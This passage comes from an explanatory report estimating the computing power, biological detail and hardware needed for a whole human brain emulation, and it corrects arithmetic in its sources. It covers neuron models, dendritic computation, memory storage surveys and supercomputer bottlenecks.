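The last column mixes different units, because a "synaptic operation" is not equivalent to a computer instruction. Some entries are also doubtful. Carlsmith gives 10^21 for both Thagard and Tuszynski, but the roadmap's figure for Tuszynski is ten million times higher. Thagard's protein count, as Carlsmith quotes it, also contains an arithmetic error. It gives a billion times 100 billion as 10^17 instead of 10^20.

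The entry without an author looks a thousand times too low. It multiplies 10^15 compartments by 1,200 operations each for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how charged atoms crossing a neuron's membrane produce a spike. But Carlsmith cites the same source, a 2004 paper by Eugene Izhikevich, for a figure of 1,200 operations per millisecond. Running all the compartments in real time would therefore take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

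The estimates in the table vary enormously, mostly because people disagree about what to count. Thagard and Tuszynski reached higher figures than Kurzweil because they assumed that smaller, far more numerous parts of the brain do the computing, not because they had evidence that the brain is faster than he thought.

### A budget for the whole brain

The most thorough survey of these methods is Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI might reach human abilities. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and grouped the methods into four types. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals, the functional method scales up from an estimate for one part of the brain, the limit method uses the energy needed to erase bits, and the communication method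 uses the flow of information in the brain.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. It rests on the idea that whatever happens inside a cell can affect a person's abilities only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest. The first cost is the effect of each spike that arrives at a synapse:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

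The model must also work out when each neuron fires:

10^11 neurons × 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The top of this second range would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron, if each neuron is modeled as a single compartment. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to regard even that as more detail than necessary. Learning adds up to 10^17 FLOP/s, though possibly much less, because many of the changes involved are slow. The brain also uses other signals, including chemicals that spread between cells, signals from non-neuronal cells, and direct electrical links. Carlsmith's best guess is that these add little, mostly because they are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes. The total therefore stays at roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

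The range could be too low. It assumes that a model needs to compute at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the model had to update every synapse once per millisecond, it would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Individual neurons may also be more complicated than the range assumes. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and their network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

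It could also be too high. Someone who used the same method on a V100 chip without understanding how it works would overestimate its power by a factor of about 200,000. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Neurons may likewise work in groups that a model could summarise. In one study, about ten variables were enough to describe the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons.

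Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing. But those arguments are weaker for uploading, because an emulation can't average over a group of neurons if the differences between them store part of what the person knows.

As a check, Carlsmith scales up from a network that recognises objects in photographs. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so keeping up with a person would take 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate assumes that truly human-level recognition would cost 100 times as much, and that it uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity. The whole brain would then need

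10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

at the higher percentage, or 10^16 at the lower one. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up" and compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The result falls inside the mechanistic range, but it is only weak support.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10 percent. These are personal judgements, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the experts disagreed and that those who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower numbers. The experts also started from different assumptions. Some trust simple models until there is evidence that they leave out something important, while others assume that every biological detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't.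 Without better data, the estimates depend heavily on which assumption one starts from.

### How recent papers use the figures

Once an estimate exists, other people use it as a unit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates how much machine thinking different amounts of energy could support, and expresses the answer in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 FLOP/s. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If all of it powered computers that performed 10^12 FLOP per joule, the total would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or

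2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^16 = 2 billion brain-equivalents.

The same computers would count as 20 billion brains using Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, or 20 million using the 10^18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for a spiking emulation. Sharma acknowledges an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten in either direction and calls the unit a "rough yardstick". He doesn't claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind, and he notes that whole brain emulation would raise further problems of structure and data.

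Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, is warier of this kind of conversion. The report forecasts how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. These systems need not be copies of people. Earlier writers, including Bostrom and Carlsmith, approached the subject by counting basic operations. Shiller notes that counting operations avoids having to decide where one digital mind ends and another begins, but that it helps only if people know what the different totals mean. The report therefore counts individuals, partly by predicting how many jobs and social roles such systems will fill. A second forecast does start from the supply of AI chips, but it needs extra assumptions to convert computing power into a number of minds.

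### Comparing a brain with a chip

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so an estimate in FLOP/s describes how much computing a particular kind of machine would need to imitate a brain. The estimate depends on how good the imitation has to be. A person needs several minutes and an immense number of spikes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which a chip does in one operation. But a chip may need hundreds of operations to imitate one neuron for a millisecond.

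Better data might not settle which of the brain's activities a model has to imitate. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it. As Carlsmith recounts, they found interesting patterns with these methods but not an explanation of how the chip processed information. Jonas and Kording could tell what the methods had missed because engineers already know how the 6502 works, but nobody can check an account of the brain that way.

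At peak speed, the fastest chips have already passed the best-known estimates. Sharma puts Nvidia's Rubin processor, which entered volume production in 2026, at about 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is fifty times Carlsmith's central figure and five times Sharma's. This peak speed is for very rough arithmetic on four-bit numbers, with a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. At Sharma's more realistic rate of 10^12 FLOP per joule, a processor drawing two kilowatts would reach 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is twice Carlsmith's figure but a fifth of Sharma's.

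Such a chip needs the right software to be even an unfinished mind. For AI, most of that software comes from training, which can take far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. An upload's software would have to come from a brain scan instead. The chip would also need enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to run the resulting model.

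## How much biological detail would an emulation have to include?

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation of a human brain would need, which is the main reason nobody knows how much computing it would take. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons might run on 10^15 FLOP/s, while a model of every molecule would need about 10^43. Most specialists who have given an opinion expect an emulation to need detail at the level of individual neurons and synapses, or somewhat finer. The evidence for that view is reasonable but incomplete, and even within that range the computing required varies widely.

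### Scale separation

People can often predict the behaviour of a large system without tracking its smallest parts. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Its light comes from many atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but a physicist can predict how the beam grows and fades using equations for the light alone. Similarly, an engineer can predict what a logic circuit will do without following the currents inside it. Both systems have scale separation, which means the underlying events are so much smaller or faster than the large-scale behaviour that predicting it doesn't require their details.

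Turbulent water contains swirls of every size, with no such gap between scales. Each size affects the next, so nobody can predict the path of one large swirl without simulating the tiny ones, though engineers can still estimate the average drag on a ship. Similarly, if the brain lacks scale separation, a model that omits fine detail might show realistic sleep rhythms but fail to reproduce what a particular person would think or do.

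Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels at which a brain model might be able to leave out finer detail. A short rule for how a synapse responds might replace the chemistry inside it. If that rule weren't enough, the model might need chemical concentrations but not the position of each molecule. They think it less likely that a model could represent only minicolumns, narrow columns of roughly a hundred neurons in the cortex, instead of individual neurons. If every model that was practical to run left out causes that mattered, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

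Some evidence suggests that modelling groups of neurons wouldn't be detailed enough. In a 2008 experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, stimulating a single neuron could change an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so one cell among millions can sometimes affect behaviour. But the experiment doesn't show that an emulation has to model the molecules inside the cell separately, because the stimulation acted by making the whole neuron spike.

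### The cost of each level

At the 2007 Oxford workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a ladder of possible levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it and estimated the processing speed and memory that a human brain would need at each level:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | What each part of the mind does, as in early AI programs | No estimate | No estimate |
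| 2. Brain regions | Connections between 10^5 regions | No estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of 10^8 groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Spikes of 10^11 neurons and the state of 10^15 synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolites | Concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 | 10^6 |
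| 7. Proteins | Concentrations of about 1,000 proteins and other molecules in each compartment | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Ten possible states for each protein | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes are inside the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and speed of 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate |

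Each processing figure comes from multiplying the number of items by the arithmetic that each one needs per time step and the number of steps per second. For populations, this gives

10^13 connections × 1 FLOP × 100 steps per second = 10^15 FLOP/s.

For single molecules, it gives

10^25 molecules × 1,000 FLOP × 10^15 steps per second = 10^43 FLOP/s.

Much of the difference in computing comes from how often the model has to be updated. Molecules move so fast that a model has to update them every millionth of a billionth of a second, while the average activity of a group of neurons changes slowly enough that a hundred updates per second will do.

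For the spiking network, the same multiplication gives 10^19 FLOP/s (10^15 connections × 10 FLOP each × 1,000 steps per second), but the printed total is 10^18. The lower figure would be right for 10^14 synapses, which is at the bottom of the usual range for a human brain. The 10^18 estimate for a spiking emulation is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

The electrophysiology row may contain an error in the opposite direction. It multiplies 10^15 compartments by 1,000 FLOP and by 10^4 steps per second, but Sandberg and Bostrom label the 1,000 FLOP as the computation for one millisecond, so the multiplier should be 1,000 per second. On that reading the total is 10^21, which agrees with the corrected figure of 1.2 × 10^21 for a compartment model in the previous section. With both corrections, adding the electrical detail inside neurons would multiply the computation for a spiking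 model by about a hundred, rather than the ten thousand implied by the table.

A much larger slip affects memory. An appendix to the roadmap describes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, and 14 one-byte numbers per compartment. The memory should be

10^11 × 10^4 × 14 × 8 bits = 1.12 × 10^17 bits,

or about 14,000 terabytes, which is close to the table's figure for electrophysiology. The appendix gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits. This is too high by a factor of 10^11, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the wrong figure in 2025 as the top of the roadmap's range for storage.

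A working emulation is unlikely to use the levels of detail in the bottom rows. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that simulations of individual atoms usually cover less than a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and only a few microseconds on the best hardware. An ion channel, a protein pore that lets charged atoms through the cell membrane, can take milliseconds or longer to open or close. Atomic simulations are too slow to run even one neuron for a useful length of time, but researchers can use them to work out how a channel behaves and then put a simple rule for it into a model that needs less computing.

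The models in the upper rows take little computing power to run but require much more understanding of the brain. To replace a brain region with a program that does the same job, researchers would have to know what the region does and how. A molecular model relies mostly on basic physics. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect that the first emulations might need more detail than later ones, because researchers wouldn't yet know what they could safely leave out.

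An informal poll at the 2007 workshop found a rough consensus that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about less detailed models. Two others thought that parts of level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, although a mature emulation could run mostly on levels 4 and 5. Fiala argued that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably at least level 6 to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals inside the cell contribute.

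The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom name only thirteen participants, who had come to a workshop on brain emulation and included philosophers and an economist. Even if they were right, the computing requirement would still be uncertain by a factor of ten million, because the table's figures for levels 4 to 6 range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

### What one neuron costs

The simplest common model of a spiking neuron is called integrate-and-fire. It treats the cell as a leaky container for electric charge. If u is the voltage across the cell membrane, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ the time the charge takes to leak away, then

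τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I.

When the voltage u reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets u. The model has one equation and leaves out the mechanism that produces a spike.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the spike itself. In its standard form,

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L),

where V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the largest possible conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows its own equation, so the computer has to update four linked quantities in very short steps.

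In 2004 Eugene Izhikevich compared how much computation these and other models need and counted how many features of real neurons' firing each could reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom report the results. The last column below is each model's computation multiplied by 10^11 neurons and 1,000 milliseconds per second, leaving out synapses.

| Model | Features reproduced | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
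|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 5 | 10 | 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | 21 | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hindmarsh–Rose | 18 | 120 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| Morris–Lecar | 14 | 600 | 6 × 10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 19 | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

Izhikevich's own model has two variables and reproduces at least as many features as Hodgkin–Huxley with about a hundredth of the computation. If this held for the whole brain, an emulation could leave out a great deal of biological detail. But the model's variables don't correspond to particular ion channels, so if a drug or hormone altered one type of channel, someone would have to work out new settings for the model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model could include the change directly.

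The difference in computation is also less certain than it appears in the table. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison by Skocik and Long, in which the Izhikevich model's computing requirement rose to hundreds or even thousands of FLOP per millisecond when the researchers demanded greater accuracy. The model's behaviour can also change with the length of the time step.

All of these figures treat the neuron as a single point with the same voltage everywhere. Real neurons have long, branching fibres called dendrites, which receive most of their inputs, and the voltage differs from place to place. In a compartment model, each piece of the cell therefore has to be small enough to have roughly one voltage. In a simple fibre, a steady voltage V₀ fades with distance x according to

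V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ),

where λ is called the length constant and is typically 2 to 5 millimetres. Over a twentieth of that length, the voltage falls by about 5 percent. Modellers could therefore use pieces about 100 micrometres long in a straight fibre, but where the dendrites branch heavily they need pieces of 10 micrometres or less.

Each compartment takes roughly as much computation as a whole point neuron. With Hodgkin–Huxley equations, simulating the whole brain needs 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with one compartment per neuron, 6 × 10^17 with five, and 1.2 × 10^21 with ten thousand. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers often consider two to five compartments enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review with a similar conclusion, with a possible exception for some of the more complicated processing in dendrites.

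### Are dendrites small computers?

That exception may be important. A point neuron adds up its inputs, so if either of two inputs alone makes it fire, both together will too. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, describes dendrites in some human neurons that produce a local electrical pulse in response to either of two inputs but not to both at once. Computer scientists call this operation "exclusive or", and no single point neuron can perform it. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, another review, explains that these pulses are strongest when the input just reaches the threshold and weaken as the input grows.

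Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is. They fed many patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the large neurons that carry signals out of the cortex, and recorded its output. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict that output from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The smallest network that did this well needed seven layers. According to *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, ELSC, its size was about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons for one biological cell.

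Most of this complexity came from the NMDA receptor, a type of synaptic receptor that responds to a chemical signal only if the voltage around it is already raised. As a result, inputs that arrive close together on the same branch strengthen one another. In an earlier version of the work, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) found that the network needed seven layers only when the model cell included these receptors.

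The result depends on what the network has to predict. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev and colleagues wanted to predict the timing of each spike, which is harder. An emulation would probably need to approximate this timing, because synapses can strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fires first, with a precision of less than five milliseconds.

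Human neurons may be more complicated still. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a modelled human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron of the same kind. More independent branches would let a neuron distinguish and store more patterns. Rules that work for rodent neurons may therefore miss something that human neurons do.

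None of these studies shows that the brain uses all this capacity. Beniaguev and colleagues copied a computer model of a neuron, not a living one, and they chose the inputs. ELSC says that future work will have to find out which of these abilities the brain uses. The network Beniaguev and colleagues built is also only one way to imitate the cell. At the previous section's figure of 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, it needs about as much computing as a Hodgkin–Huxley model with ten thousand compartments. It shows that this much computing is enough for one neuron, but a better method might need less.

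Other researchers have used the same idea to make simulations faster. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) trained artificial neural networks to replace detailed neuron models. The networks reproduced the way NMDA receptors boost inputs that arrive close together. A commentary by Davison and Appukuttan (2022), *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, describes this as a promising way to simulate large circuits. An emulation may therefore need to reproduce the effects of dendrites, but not to calculate the voltage in every branch. However, much of the speedup may come from hardware designed for neural networks, so the saving in arithmetic could be smaller.

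### Chemicals, glia and electrical links

Most large brain models include only spikes and ordinary synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom made informal estimates of how likely an emulation is to need various other features, and how hard they would be to add:

| Feature | Likely to be needed? | Difficulty of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses after repeated use | Very likely | Minor |
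| Chemical signals that nobody has discovered yet | Very likely | Minor |
| Ion channels that nobody has discovered yet | Very likely | Minor |
| Chemicals that spread through the space between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and regrowing branches | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia (cells in the brain that are not neurons) | Possible | Minor |
| Effects of one neuron's electric field on its neighbours | Possible | Medium |

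The "minor" ratings describe the work of adding a feature to a model once researchers understand it. Finding an unknown chemical signal and learning what it does could take years of experiments.

Neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how neurons respond, are the clearest example of detail an emulation must include, because they affect mood, learning and consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom count more than 200 of them and expect researchers to find around 50 more chemical transmitters. Zanichelli and colleagues emphasise neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that include many neuromodulators. Worms bred without particular neuropeptides show many behavioural defects, and in fruit flies these molecules help control feeding, aggression and sleep. No specific mechanism removes neuropeptides after release, so their effects can last much longer than a spike.

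Neuromodulators probably wouldn't add much to the computing cost, because they act slowly and over relatively large areas. Dopamine from one synapse can affect others up to 20 micrometres away, and the gas nitric oxide can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. A model could divide the brain into small cubes and track the concentrations in each. With cubes 10 micrometres wide, a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres would contain

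(1.4 × 10^−3 m³) ÷ (10^−5 m)³ = 1.4 × 10^12 cubes.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a figure of 1.4 × 10^12 cubes when discussing electric fields, but elsewhere they give 1.4 × 10^18 for cubes of the same size, which is a million times too high. With the lower figure, tracking 200 chemicals at one byte each would take 280 terabytes, a small addition to the 8,000 terabytes that a spiking network already needs. It would be harder to find out how each chemical affects each type of neuron.

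Gap junctions could take a disproportionate amount of computing for their number. Ordinary synapses act when a spike arrives, so a program can ignore them the rest of the time. But current flows through a gap junction whenever the two cells have different voltages, so the program has to update both cells together at every step. Sandberg and Bostrom note that this makes some fast simulation methods much slower. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions among the features whose importance is still poorly understood.

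Glia respond to neuromodulators and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would need at least ten times as much memory if glial signals carried detailed information. It would need much less than ten times the processing, because these signals change over seconds. If glia mainly regulate the local supply of energy and oxygen, a few averages might be enough.

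### Learning

A model with fixed synapses could behave normally for a short time but couldn't form lasting memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compare such an emulation to a severely confused person with amnesia. It might be enough for a researcher testing a few minutes of brain activity, but it would be a poor form of survival.

The simplest models of learning store one number for each synapse and increase it when the neurons on both sides are active together. The most detailed models track more than 30 substances, and researchers have linked about 200 to changes in synapses. Many may be backups that help do the same few jobs reliably. Sandberg and Bostrom think that one number per synapse is very probably too simple, but that a handful would cover most of what experimenters have observed.

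The time step matters as much as the number of substances. Suppose a model did track 200 substances in each of 10^15 synapses, with 10 FLOP for each update. Updating them once per second would take

10^15 × 200 × 10 × 1 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s,

which is comparable to a spiking model without them. Updating them every tenth of a millisecond would take 2 × 10^22. Many of the changes behind long-term memory take minutes or hours, so the slower schedule may be enough for most of them. Memory is the bigger problem: one byte for each substance would come to 200,000 terabytes, 25 times as much as the spiking network.

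Over months, neurons also grow new branches and lose old ones. Simulating this would take little computation because it happens so slowly, but the model would have to include the shape of each cell and what makes it grow. Zanichelli and colleagues leave neuromodulators, glia and long-term learning out of both human brain models they use to estimate computing needs, so their estimates don't cover an upload that could remember what happened to it the day before.

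### Noise and chaos

No emulation could follow the original brain's activity exactly for long. In a chaotic system, a small error δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(kt),

where k measures how fast errors grow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors in a brain model grow tenfold every 100 milliseconds. Making the model a thousand times more accurate would then keep it in step with the brain for only another 300 milliseconds. Adding detail in order to match every spike would be hopeless.

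The brain doesn't respond in exactly the same way every time. Synapses often fail to release their chemicals when a spike arrives, and some processes inside them involve so few molecules that chance affects the outcome. Sandberg and Bostrom's rule is that a model's errors only have to be smaller than this noise. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a practical version in which researchers would repeat the same experiment on an animal, measure how much the activity varies, and accept any model whose errors stay within that variation.

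This proposal greatly reduces the detail required. A model can use a random number generator to make synapses fail as often as real ones do, without calculating when each molecule will hit a receptor. Noise also limits how precisely a computer has to store each value. Electrical recordings from brain tissue have background noise of tens of microvolts, and a spike spans about 100 millivolts. A 14-bit number can divide that span into steps of about 6 microvolts, so finer steps would probably add nothing.

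But being smaller than the noise isn't enough if the errors all point the same way. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 inputs at once, each of which varies randomly by 20 percent. The random variations mostly cancel, so the total varies by only

20% ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.6%.

If the model makes every synapse 5 percent too strong, each error is well within that synapse's noise. But the total is also 5 percent too high, which is about eight times its normal variation. A scan that slightly overestimated the strength of every synapse could therefore change how easily the whole brain became excited. Small, consistent errors in learning could also accumulate over months until the upload's character changed. Researchers would need to check the model's behavior in groups of neurons and over long periods, as well as in single cells and short recordings.

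### Where neuroscientists think memories are stored

In an emulation of a particular person, the details that matter most are those that store the person's memories. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Other possible storage sites include chemical changes to DNA, the insulation around axons, and the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons.

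Some findings suggest that long-term memories depend on lasting structure. Drugs that stop cells from making new proteins disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or soon after training, but not six days later. It is less clear which structure is involved. When brain tissue is cooled, the tiny spines that carry many synapses can disappear from neurons, then return in the same places when the tissue warms up. People can keep their memories through deep surgical cooling, so if their spines also disappear, something else must preserve the information about where the spines were.

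For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about these questions between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people who had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 12 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second responded. People interested in brain preservation or emulation may have been more likely to respond, although paying participants would have attracted others too.

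Of those surveyed, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details. This view fits level 4 or 5 of the roadmap's table. But a majority also thought a scan would have to record the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules.

These answers are compatible. A synapse's strength might be all that matters for memory, but a scan might still need to detect certain molecules to measure it. The emulation could then store the strength as one number and discard the molecular data. In the mouse cortex, at least, measuring a synapse's size may be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues in which size reliably predicted strength.

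The neuroscientists disagreed more about whether a scan could be enough. 45.6 percent thought it would be possible in principle to read out a specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a perfect static record of a brain that included its biomolecules, while 32.1 percent disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

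Survey participants also estimated the probability that a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median probability that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to create a whole brain emulation was also about 40 percent.

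An experiment could test one part of this disagreement. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation support an eventual $100,000 prize for the first team to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. The prize was still unclaimed in December 2025, when Middlebrooks (2025) discussed whether this was possible with a panel of five experts in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*

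Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when whole brain emulation might be achieved, and the median forecasts were about 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for mice and 2125 for humans. The participants had no successful emulations to base these dates on. Specialists in memory had no obvious advantage, since neither research background nor expertise made a significant difference to whether people thought memories could be read from brain structure alone.

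## What kind of machine would be needed to run it?

To run a fairly simple spiking model of a human brain in real time, engineers would probably need something like one of today's largest AI data centres, with thousands of chips, several thousand terabytes of fast memory and quick links between the chips. More detailed models would need far more. Researchers have run spiking networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but more slowly than real time and with mostly invented wiring. In the most recent run, the chips worked at about 1 percent of their peak speed, largely because data couldn't reach them fast enough.

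### Memory and links between chips

A processor can only calculate with numbers that have reached it, so a computer's usefulness depends on its memory capacity, its memory bandwidth (how fast the processors can read from memory) and its interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chips can send data to one another). Brain models need a lot of all three because the computer has to store a huge number of synapses and does only a few arithmetic steps with each one it reads.

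Processors have improved much faster than the parts that supply them with data, a gap engineers call the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for interconnect bandwidth. Over twenty years, those rates multiply processing speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110 and interconnect bandwidth by 29.

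Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed twenty years later, runs at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has about 5,400 terabytes. Speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold, so El Capitan has about an eightieth as much memory per unit of speed as the Earth Simulator had.

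A single chip shows why bandwidth matters. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that runs most AI systems. It has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read about 8 terabytes per second, so reading its whole memory once takes

288 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 0.036 seconds, or 36 milliseconds.

If synapse data filled that memory and the program had to read all of it for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, a common time step in brain models, the simulation would run at least 360 times slower than real time. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help, because the limit is how fast the memory can be read.

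Spikes cause a different problem because they travel between chips as many tiny messages. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, measured this traffic in a network of 86 billion neurons on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. Sending 357-byte messages would use about 4.4 percent of a link's capacity.

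Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by bundling messages that were going the same way. They also used the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. In their model this delay averaged 76 time steps, so the computer could often send a spike well before it was due at the receiving neuron. The simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software.

Even with these improvements, it sustained only 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The 18,432 nodes (separate computers) in the run had a combined peak speed of

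18,432 × 1.206 × 10^14 = 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s,

so the simulation used about 1.1 percent of it. A machine's advertised speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast it could run a brain.

### Time-driven and event-driven simulation

The amount of computing also depends on how the program handles time. A time-driven program updates every neuron at fixed time steps. An event-driven program keeps a queue of future events, such as spikes due to arrive, and jumps from one to the next. The event-driven approach suits integrate-and-fire neurons, because a formula gives their exact voltage at any moment between spikes.

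Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the cost of each method per second of brain activity:

time-driven cost = c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

event-driven cost = (c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron, F the average firing rate and dt the time step. The other terms are the amounts of computation needed to update a neuron once (c_U), deliver a spike to one synapse (c_P), predict a neuron's next spike (c_S), and put an event into the queue and take it out again (c_Q).

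Take 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, firing once per second, and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. The two quantities that matter are

N/dt = 10^11 ÷ 10^−4 = 10^15 neuron updates per second

and

F × N × p = 1 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^15 spike deliveries per second.

They are equal because each neuron receives 10,000 spikes per second, or one per time step on average, so an event-driven program would have almost no quiet periods to skip. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect the two methods to be about equally fast.

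The balance changes with the firing rate. The table below assumes that updating a neuron takes 5 FLOP, as in the simplest integrate-and-fire model, and that delivering a spike takes 1 FLOP. It also assumes 5 FLOP for prediction and queueing together, but that figure is only an illustration.

| Average firing rate | Time-driven (FLOP/s) | Event-driven (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 spikes per second | 5.1 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
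| 1 spike per second | 6 × 10^15 | 10^16 |
| 10 spikes per second | 1.5 × 10^16 | 10^17 |

Both formulas assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. But in many models, each synapse produces a current that rises and fades after a spike. A simple time-driven program would update every one of these currents at every step, which comes to

10^11 × 10^4 ÷ 10^−4 = 10^19 synapse updates per second.

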